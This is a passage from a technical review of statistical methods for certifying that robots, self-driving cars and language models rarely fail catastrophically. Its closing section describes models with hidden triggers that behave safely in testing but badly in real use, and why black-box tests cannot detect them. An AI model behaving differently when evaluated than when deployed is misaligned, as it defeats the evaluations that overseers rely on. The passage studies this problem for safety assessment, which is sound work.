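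The researchers first learn roughly where failures occur by choosing many test points near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe states. They then draw a share of the trials from that region and the rest from the usual distribution, so no importance weight exceeds W = 1/h, where h is the share of usual trials. They compute an upper limit on the failure rate with Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, multiplying its range term by W because the weighted scores lie between 0 and W instead of 0 and 1.

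In one test, a car had to brake behind another. In the simplified model, the car could brake at 8 m/s², but the simulator allowed only 3 m/s². The true failure rate was about 0.8%, and nearly all the failures were near the edge of the supposedly safe set. The new limit approached the true rate faster than the usual limit, which is based on counting failures. In a test with a small drone, the learned region missed some of the failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the trials from it. After a million trials, with an error probability of one in a million, the new limit was 1.38% and the usual limit was 1.43%, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%.

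Neither failure was very rare, and the advantage would not hold for a policy that almost never fails. If half of the trials are normal ones, W is 2, and certifying a rate below 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes about 172,000 trials even if none fails, compared with 29,956 for the ordinary zero-failure test. The new bound is better only when enough failures occur for a lower variance to outweigh its larger range term.

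DNV, a company that took part in the research, notes in its plain-language account *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee also requires the simulator to match the real system well enough and the assumed distribution of operating conditions to be appropriate.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

All these methods need to reach the failures, or something close to them, during the test. Jones and colleagues instead estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a larger set than the one they test. Their starting point is each query's own failure probability, p_i, which can be above zero even if the model has answered safely so far. The method has three steps:

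1. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p_i), which rises with p_i.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the worst query among n.

The line comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of maximums. For many distributions, this logarithm falls in nearly a straight line once the scores are high enough. It follows that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's failure probability by the same factor. If the worst query fails once in a million attempts in a set of 100, and once in 100,000 in a set of 1,000, that factor is 5/6:

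| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (predicted) | about 1 in 3,000 |

The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests they calculated the probability that a model would give one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single run per query. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were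 within a factor of ten.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been far off. One unusual query can considerably change a forecast based on ten. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that would reveal useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but failures were more common. This approach also takes at least 100 answers per query, which the researchers suggested reducing with importance sampling.

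The forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which would be false if attackers changed their methods after a model's release. They also assume that the ten worst test queries already follow the line. Jones and colleagues checked predictions for query sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but have not tested it there.

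Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. They measured 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. But the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and random assignment put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

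## What can stand in for real trials that are too many or too dangerous?

A test meant to certify that catastrophes are rare can itself cause one. The zero-failure test takes about 3/p0 real trials and ends at the first failure, so it causes at most one catastrophe. But that one is likely unless the policy is much safer than the target requires. A policy exactly at the target rate gets through with probability 5%, and one with f times that rate gets through with probability 0.05^f. The test therefore causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − 0.05^f:

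| True catastrophe rate | Chance that the test causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ten times the target | practically 100% |
| Equal to the target | 95% |
| Half of the target | 78% |
| A tenth of the target | 26% |
| A hundredth of the target | 3% |

To keep this chance below 1%, the policy's failure rate has to be about 300 times lower than the target. A tester who already knew the rate was that low would have little need for the test.

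Tests that are less likely to reject good policies do more harm because they need more trials. With a target failure rate of 0.001, the test that allows 12 failures takes 19,400 trials, and a policy at half the target rate would fail almost ten times on average during them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Those miles would include about 96 deaths, compared with about 120 if humans drove the same distance. The harm a test adds therefore depends on whether its trials replace something more dangerous.

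### What a clean record shows to someone who knows nothing else

Engineers usually know something about a policy before its first trial, such as how earlier versions performed and what reviewers found in the design. *Bayesian* statistics combines this knowledge with trial results. The assessor describes their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the *prior*. They multiply it by the probability of the observed results at each possible rate, then rescale the product to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. Bayesian confidence in a claim is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the results, whereas a certificate's confidence only limits how often the procedure passes a bad policy.

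Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free period shows to someone with almost no prior beliefs. Suppose that a program has run for t0 hours without failing and has an unknown failure rate of λ per hour. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Before the test, treat every value of λ as equally plausible.
2. At rate λ, the chance of no failure in t0 hours is e^(−λt0). The posterior is therefore t0 × e^(−λt0).
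3. At rate λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt).
4. Averaging this chance over the posterior gives ∫ t0 × e^(−λ(t0 + t)) dλ = t0/(t0 + t).

When t equals t0, the result is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. For 95% confidence, the further period can be only 1/19 as long as the failure-free run so far. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

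Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor with real prior beliefs. After a test of only 1,000 hours, this assessor must conclude that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion implies a 45.8% chance before the test begins, and another implies 49.9%. The test adds almost nothing, so the assessor has to believe the claim nearly as strongly beforehand.

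Such a belief could come from a development method's track record. If all n products made with the method were satisfactory, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product is satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new product misses its target. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They find that combining a good development record with a clean test raises confidence, but not dramatically.

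### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. The choice of prior matters little when data are plentiful, but it can determine the answer when there are few or no failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for much less, such as 90% confidence that a car's rate of fatal accidents is no higher than an engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim being assessed.

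For a failure-free record, this least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It places the stated confidence, θ, exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above the claimed limit, p0. The good cars are then as dangerous as the stated belief allows, and the bad ones are as safe as a bad car can be, so a clean record distinguishes them as poorly as possible. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p0 is

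θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n)

For small rates, the number of miles that brings this to 95% is about

n = (ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(θ/(1 − θ)))/(p0 − ε)

Zhao and colleagues take the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as p0 and a hundredth of it as ε. The first and last rows below are their results, and the middle one follows from the formula:

| Confidence in the goal before road tests | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
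|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who gives the engineering goal even odds of being met therefore needs about as many miles as the zero-failure test, which takes 275 million. Strong prior evidence cuts this distance to a quarter, and weak prior evidence increases it.

The 90% belief is demanding because it means being nearly sure, before the car has driven on a public road, that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief might come from simple safety subsystems that stop the car without relying on machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), calls it an unsolved problem to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety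 levels people want from self-driving cars.

The method is also conservative after a failure. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles if one death occurs, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The method requires more because, after a death, the least favourable prior is one in which good cars are almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

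No failure-free record, however long, can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. Prior beliefs can also limit confidence in a weaker claim. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in a new area. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an old area raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, close to a ceiling that depends on the prior beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, confidence eventually falls as the failure-free record grows, because a very long record may mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

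### Using a log from another policy

A company that already runs one policy may have logged millions of trials of it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such a log to estimate how a new policy would have scored, without running it. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value from the log. The method was meant for systems where a bad policy could be costly or dangerous to try.

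Importance sampling applied to the policy's actions can estimate a new policy's value from logged trials of an old one. At each step of a trial, the tester divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that the old policy would choose it. The product of these ratios is the trial's weight, and the average weighted score is the estimate. The old policy must have chosen partly at random, and the tester must know its probabilities.

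Suppose the old policy moves fast in 1% of its trials, chosen at random, and the new policy always moves fast. In a log of a million trials, about 10,000 have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the log gives as much information as 10,000 direct trials of the new policy. If moving fast causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that the log's fast trials contain no catastrophes. In that case, we could certify only that the rate is below 0.0003, which is ten times the break-even rate in the invented example.

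The problem is worse for longer tasks because the ratios from each step multiply. Suppose the old policy chooses at each of ten steps whether to move fast, with even odds. On average, only one logged trial in 1,024 matches a policy that always moves fast, and that trial gets a weight of 1,024. With 20 steps, about one trial in a million matches.

Large weights give the weighted scores a large range, which widens the error bounds. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) restates a theorem by Thomas and colleagues that limits this range by counting any weighted score above a threshold c as c. If scores are never negative, this capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one.

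This approach works poorly with catastrophes because they have large negative scores. In the invented example, the tester could add 10,000 to every score so that none is negative, but an ordinary trial would then score about 10,000, and random differences in the weights would change the average by far more than the 0.3 per trial that a fast policy without catastrophes gains over the cautious one.

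Even without catastrophes, the strict bounds need a lot of data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that tight bounds require too much data to be usable in fields where data is scarce, such as robotics. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use normal approximations instead. These approximations have the same weakness as plug-in variance rules whenever the log happens to contain no heavily weighted catastrophe.

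Weighting also cannot make up for actions that the old policy never takes. A billion recorded trials of the cautious policy could fail to show what happens when a machine moves fast near people. A tester can use a model to predict this, but the prediction is only as accurate as the model.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated trials are cheap and injure nobody, but a simulator may get friction, lighting or the shape of an object wrong. Running more simulated trials does not remove the resulting bias. The tester can measure it by running some real trials, simulating the same set-ups and comparing the results.

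*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* turns this idea into a method called SureSim. The tester simulates a large number of randomly drawn set-ups, picks some of them at random for real trials, and calculates

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

The second average, the *rectifier*, corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose the policy averages 0.80 over 760 simulated set-ups. In the 60 set-ups with real trials, it averages 0.75 in simulation and 0.62 in reality. The rectifier is 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. The real trials alone would give 0.62, but those 60 set-ups were probably harder than average, because the policy also scored lower on them in simulation. SureSim then uses the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to calculate a confidence interval that is valid even if the simulator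 is poor.

The simulator saves real trials only if the difference between real and simulated scores has lower variance than the real scores. If the two scores each have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² only when ρ is above 0.5.

In the paper's experiments, a robot arm had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box, and incomplete attempts could earn partial credit. The researchers converted a photograph of each of about 120 objects into a three-dimensional model for the simulator. They drew 60 paired evaluations at a time and calculated 90% intervals. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations with a single object, a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had trained further on seven objects.

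| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | about −0.05 | none |

In the first test, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the 60 real scores was an average over five starting positions, so the test still took 300 robot runs. In the last test, the researchers left out the hardest starting position. π0 did well from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

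Extra simulations eventually stop narrowing the interval, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the rectifier, which comes from the real trials. In the second test, this happened after about 500 extra simulations. The guarantee also requires that the real and simulated set-ups come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. The intervals' coverage for the real objects therefore depends on how closely the two collections resemble each other.

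These savings apply to average performance. Paired trials do not reduce the number of real trials needed to certify a very low catastrophe rate unless the tester assumes something more about the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts no catastrophes and none occur in n real trials. By the rule of three, real catastrophes that the simulator misses could still occur at a rate of up to 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.00003 takes about 100,000 pairs, as many real trials as without a simulator.

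Simulated trials can still contribute to a prior belief. Zhao and colleagues note that failure-free simulated driving would strengthen the assessor's confidence in the engineering goal. When they wrote, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and more than 20 million on the road. But no standard rate exists for converting simulated miles into confidence about driving on the road.

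### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so it is tempting to count them instead. The two are related by

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that become catastrophes

Suppose a machine comes dangerously close to a person in 3 of every 1,000 trials. For the catastrophe rate to be below 3 in 100,000 trials, fewer than 1 in 100 of these near misses can end in catastrophe. Showing this with a zero-failure test takes 299 near misses without a catastrophe. In ordinary use, 299 near misses take about 100,000 trials to occur, the same number needed to certify the catastrophe rate directly.

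Near misses therefore save trials only if the share that end in failure can be estimated without relying on ordinary trials. The tester might stage 299 close encounters with a dummy to estimate that share, then measure the near-miss rate in 10,000 ordinary trials, which would include about 30 near misses. This takes far fewer trials and is much safer, but the staged encounters have to resemble the real ones.

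The formula also assumes every catastrophe begins as an event the tester would record as a near miss. If a sensor fails and the machine strikes someone without slowing down, there may be no near miss to count. The share of near misses that become catastrophes must also stay the same from one version of the policy to the next. An update might prevent the mildest near misses, which are the most common, and leave the dangerous ones. The near-miss rate would then fall sharply while the catastrophe rate did not change.

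For self-driving cars, a widely reported statistic of this kind is the number of *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements over 51 months of Waymo's road tests. By the end, the median distance to the next one was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider forecasts of disengagements useful for planning tests, but warn that treating disengagements as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Doing so rewards companies for reducing disengagements instead of accidents. As a car improves, the human driver may also trust it more and take over less often when needed. If an update makes the car much worse, a forecast based on the past trend does not change until the next failure.

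Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call near misses and disengagements *leading indicators*, as opposed to *lagging indicators* such as actual accidents. They note that the main concern is still to establish how leading indicators relate to safety.

### Letting use grow with the failure-free record

When real trials are unavoidable, developers can limit the damage by starting with few machines. If the fast policy ran on 1,000 machines, each completing 500 trials a day, it would cause about 50 catastrophes on the first day. On one machine, the first catastrophe would come after 20 days on average, and the developer could stop the trials then. Starting small can prevent many of the later catastrophes, but it does not make the first one less likely if the policy is bad.

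Aircraft makers already use early service as evidence for later service to some extent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type might complete only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights. The tests cannot support a prediction for the whole life of the type, but the paper argues that they only need to support one for, say, the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with more aircraft.

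Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly use can expand. Their simplest model starts from a prior probability, P, that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause an accident of the kind in question. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability q per trial. After T failure-free trials, the chance of another kT without failure is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T)

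The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses the value that makes this chance smallest. That rate is low enough that the system would probably have survived so far, but high enough that it may fail soon. The result depends on k and P but not on T, so the *confidence horizon*, the amount of future use that the assessor can trust, is a fixed multiple of the failure-free record.

| Confidence horizon as a multiple of the record | Prior needed for 90% confidence | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
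|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The last row agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's result. To trust a system for 100 times as long as it has run, the assessor must have been almost as confident before it started running. Over shorter horizons, its record adds more to the assessor's confidence. An assessor who begins with 82% confidence can be 95% confident that the system will survive another period as long as the first.

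Bishop and colleagues give an example with test cars. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the cars are fault-free and accepts a 10% risk of an accident in each stage. This allows the next stage to include up to three times as much driving as the fleet has already completed without an accident. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these three months, the fleet has completed 13 car-months and may drive another 39, which is 4.3 months for nine cars. The risks of successive stages add up, but the total cannot exceed the 20% prior probability of a fault, because a fault-free system never fails.

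A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, and the horizon shrinks from k to √(k + 1) − 1 times the elapsed time. With k = 5, one year without an accident supports about another year and a half of driving, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon further, so the developer may have to raise production in steps.

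Very few people would believe that a self-driving car on public roads has no dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues replace the failure rate of zero with a very low one. This makes little difference as long as the total distance is short. In the example, each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. At one accident in 100 million kilometres, 100 car-months would add only about 1% to the risk, so the simple model is adequate for the early stages.

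The argument also requires that the system stay the same, but developers often update self-driving cars. A single accident invalidates the argument, since the assessor can no longer believe that the system is free of faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is alarming. But in large-scale use even an acceptable car will eventually have an accident, and their method does not show how much confidence should remain afterwards.

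### Whether the assumptions are easier to test

One objection applies to all of these substitutes. They reduce the number of trials by adding an assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, the catastrophe rate may be much higher than the calculation suggests. Strigini (2025) illustrates the problem in a workshop talk. Suppose that a safety analysis concludes that a system fails once in 10 million missions, and there is a 90% chance that the analysis is right. If it is wrong, the system fails once in 100 missions. The overall failure probability is then

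0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3

This is 10,000 times the figure in the analysis, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Such mistakes happen even in carefully checked systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments* (2024). Their 2022 paper adds the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket, and early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly.

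An assumption is sometimes much easier to test than the catastrophe rate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separately estimating the probability that the assumption holds and, to be safe, treating the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. In their example, a design tolerates only certain kinds of component failure, and engineers can test the components individually to find out how often other kinds occur.

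This works best when the assumption concerns something common, or something the tester can provoke safely. Suppose a machine is dangerous only above a certain speed, the policy commands a higher speed in 1% of trials, and a mechanical limiter is meant to prevent this. To keep the catastrophe rate below 0.00003, the limiter must fail in fewer than 0.3% of those cases. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 998 bench tests without a failure, with nobody nearby, instead of about 100,000 real trials. But the tests must reproduce the demands this policy places on the limiter, because, as Bishop and colleagues warn, the effectiveness of a safety monitor cannot be estimated independently of the vehicle it protects.

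Other assumptions are as hard to test as the failure rate itself. Two examples are that separately written programs fail independently, which Butler and Finelli examined, and that a simulator has no rare, dangerous errors.

A tester can also prepare for the main argument being wrong. In Strigini's example, suppose separate evidence shows that the system fails at most once in 10,000 missions even if the analysis is mistaken. The overall failure probability then falls from about 10^-3 to about 10^-5. Supporting that backup claim at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 failure-free missions, compared with 30 million for the original claim.

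Designers can also avoid depending on an extremely reliable program. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

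## When do test results fail to carry over to real use?

Every trial count so far assumes that the trials are independent, that the policy stays the same after the test, and that each condition is as common in the test as in real use. If any of these assumptions is false, the same failure-free record is weaker evidence about real use, and sometimes no evidence.

### Trials that share a cause

Suppose a tester runs a robot 100 times a day for 30 days without a failure. If the 3,000 trials are independent, the failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But trials on the same day share the light, the camera calibration and perhaps the operator, so a day with one failure is likely to have more. The correlation ρ between two trials on the same day is 0 if the day makes no difference and 1 if all of a day's trials succeed or fail together.

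The sum of m results, each with variance σ², has a variance of mσ² plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials by it gives roughly the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 10.9, so the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The loss depends on how the tester spreads the trials over days:

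| Days | Trials per day | Design effect (ρ = 0.1) | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 1.9 | about 1,580 | 0.19% |
| 30 | 100 | 10.9 | about 275 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100.9 | about 30 | 10% |

These limits are approximate because they rely on the design effect, which describes the variance of an average. A zero-failure test depends instead on the chance of seeing no failures, which varies with how the failures cluster. If the robot fails in a tenth of its trials on bad days and never on good ones, ρ is about 0.1. Thirty days without a failure then show only that fewer than 9.5% of days are bad, so the failure rate could still be about 1%, close to the figure in the table. If the failure rate instead varies smoothly from day to day, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the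 limit is about 0.4%.

The tester can't calculate ρ from a failure-free record, because identical results have no variance. The tester has to get the value from earlier tests that included failures, or from a score more detailed than pass or fail. Without such data, the tester can at least spread the trials over many days, machines and sites.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

People who test language models often create groups of this kind by sending the same prompt many times. Repeated runs measure how often the model fails on that prompt, but they provide little information about how often it fails on prompts in general. Estimating that rate requires new prompts.

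*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a few runs per prompt with many. It tested GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 225 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each risk category. In the short test, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness in word choice. In the long test, each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

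In the short test, 14.4% of answers were failures, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had none. Three models failed in about 7% to 11% of their answers. The fourth failed in about 32%, but it too had no failures on roughly two thirds of its prompts. In the long test, many prompts that had looked safe produced failures. Some models refused a prompt on some runs and complied with it on others, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs.

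If runs are independent, as Broadwater assumes, short tests do not systematically underestimate the average failure rate, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Each run of a prompt has the same chance of failing, so three runs per prompt give the right average in the long run. A short test is much worse than a long one at identifying the prompts that sometimes fail. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, three runs have a 6% chance of showing a failure, and 100 runs have an 87% chance.

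The short test's results also show how strongly the failures cluster. If every combination of prompt and model had the same 14.4% failure rate, about 63% would show no failures in three runs, but 82% did. A beta distribution fitted to these figures gives a correlation of roughly 0.8 between runs of the same combination. For estimating one model's average failure rate over new prompts, three runs on each of 225 prompts then give about as much information as 260 independent trials. Running each prompt 100 times adds 21,825 runs but raises that number only to about 280.

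Repeated runs are worthwhile when a particular prompt matters, for instance because thousands of people will send it. To estimate how often the model fails overall, the best use of a fixed number of runs is to run each new prompt once, provided a new prompt takes no more time or money than a repeat. The prompts must also resemble real requests. Broadwater took equal numbers of prompts from each risk category, so its averages describe the benchmark and not ordinary use.

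### When the policy changes

A certificate applies to the version that was tested, but developers often update robots and language models. Gao and colleagues note that a robot's newly trained parameters need validation before release. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, a record of past use is acceptable only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions.

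Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this rule too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the earlier record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much it should count. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) write in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that assessors have long used older systems' failure histories in this way, typically for purely mechanical or hardware systems, and that software makes it harder.

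An earlier version's record can count as evidence about a new version if there is a good argument that the new one is no worse. Salako and colleagues give several examples, such as when the developer may have removed known defects or added an independent monitor that can stop the machine. With such a monitor, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. None of these arguments is certain, since a bug fix can introduce a new bug and a safety device can occasionally do harm. The assessor therefore assigns a probability, φ, to the claim that the change did no harm, based on how often similar changes have done harm.

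When φ is combined with the old record, more clean miles in the old setting can lower confidence in the new one. In an example by Salako and colleagues, a self-driving car moves from one city to another. The target is one fatal accident in 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than that in each city. Enough clean miles in the old city can reduce the clean miles needed in the new city for 95% confidence, possibly to zero. But when φ is 95%, confidence in the new city peaks after about 460 million clean miles in the old city and then falls. The better the old city's record, the harder it is for the new city to be at least as safe, and the assessor has not said how likely that is when the old city is extremely safe.

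Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, remove this effect with the stronger assumption that the change has the same probability φ of doing no harm, however safe the old version really was. Adding a safety monitor can justify this assumption, but better development methods in general may not, because they show only that new systems tend to be safer than old ones. As the old version's failure-free record grows without limit, the lowest possible confidence that the new version is within the target approaches the value given by the formula for conservative Bayesian inference on a single system, with φ in place of the prior confidence in the engineering goal. Before any trials of the new version, this value is φ, so even an unlimited failure-free record for the old version guarantees no more confidence in the new one than the assessor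 has that the change did no harm.

For the target of 0.00003 from the example of the cautious and the fast policy, with an engineering goal 100 times lower, the formula gives these requirements:

| Confidence that the change did no harm (φ) | Failure-free trials of the new version for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 99,000 |
| 80% | about 52,000 |
| 90% | about 25,000 |
| 95% | none |

The last row would in theory let a developer skip testing the new version, but only with a practically unlimited record of the old one and very good grounds for the 95%. Doubts also accumulate over updates. If each of ten updates has an independent 5% chance of doing harm, the chance that all ten were harmless is only about 60%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues add that changes made to improve a self-driving car's performance do not necessarily make it safer.

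### When conditions differ from the test

Even an unchanged policy can fail more often in use than in testing if difficult situations are more common in use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses the term *operational profile* for the probabilities of different demands on a system in use.

As in importance sampling, let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of situation x in use and in testing, and let r(x) be the policy's failure rate there. If no situation is more than B times as common in use as in testing, then P(x) ≤ B × Q(x) for every x, and

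failure rate in use = Σ P(x)r(x) ≤ B × Σ Q(x)r(x) = B × failure rate in testing

Suppose snow makes up 1% of a car's test trips but 20% of its trips in use, with no other differences. B is then 20, so 2,995 trips without a failure certify a failure rate below 0.1% under test conditions but only below 2% in use. Calculating the limit directly gives a similar result. About 30 of the test trips were in snow, which limits the failure rate in snow to 9.5%. Since a fifth of trips in use are in snow, failures in snow are limited to 1.9% of all trips in use. Certifying 0.1% in use with the same mix of test trips would take about 60,000 trips without a failure. If snow made up 20% of test trips, as it does in use, 2,995 would be enough.

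A tester can also reweight an unrepresentative set of existing results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does this by dividing situations into classes and comparing each class's share of the tests with its modelled probability in use. If the car fails on 2% of snowy trips and 0.1% of others, and snowy trips make up about 1% of the tests but 20% of use, the unweighted failure rate is about 0.12% and the reweighted rate is 0.48%. Even with the right probabilities, the reweighted rate is still misleading if conditions within a class differ between testing and use, for example if all the snow in the tests was light.

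Deliberately harsh tests avoid the need for exact probabilities. Salako and colleagues show that if the types of situation with the highest failure rates are more common in testing than in use, the tested failure rate is at least as high as the rate in use. A test with snow on half the trips would give the car a failure rate of 1.05%, safely above 0.48%. This works only if the tester correctly identifies the difficult types and keeps the conditions within each type realistic. If the car handled snow well but failed in low sun, a test with extra snow would make it look safer than it is.

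No value of B covers a situation that never occurs in the tests, because its probability there is 0. If 1% of trips in use involve such a situation, the failure rate could be up to one percentage point higher than the rate in the tests, however many trials the tester runs. New situations can be ordinary. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot may recognize a new cup but be unable to grip it.

### Hidden triggers

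Situations that the tester has not thought to classify may cause failures. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, models this as a hidden condition, or *trigger*, that makes an otherwise safe model behave badly. The trigger is present in at most a share t of tests but in at least a share u of real use. Without it, a *black-box* tester, who sees only inputs and outputs, cannot distinguish the model from a safe one.

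The first result concerns *passive* testing, in which the tester draws n inputs at random from the test conditions and has no samples from real use. Let L be the difference in average loss with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the average loss in use, there is a model, either the safe one or the one with the trigger, for which the expected error is at least

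(uL/4) × (1 − t)^n

With probability at least (1 − t)^n, no test contains the trigger, and the tester sees the same results from both models. The tester must then give both the same estimate, although their true losses in use differ by at least uL. The estimate's errors for the two models therefore add up to at least uL, so they average at least uL/2. This reasoning gives a bound twice as high as the published one.

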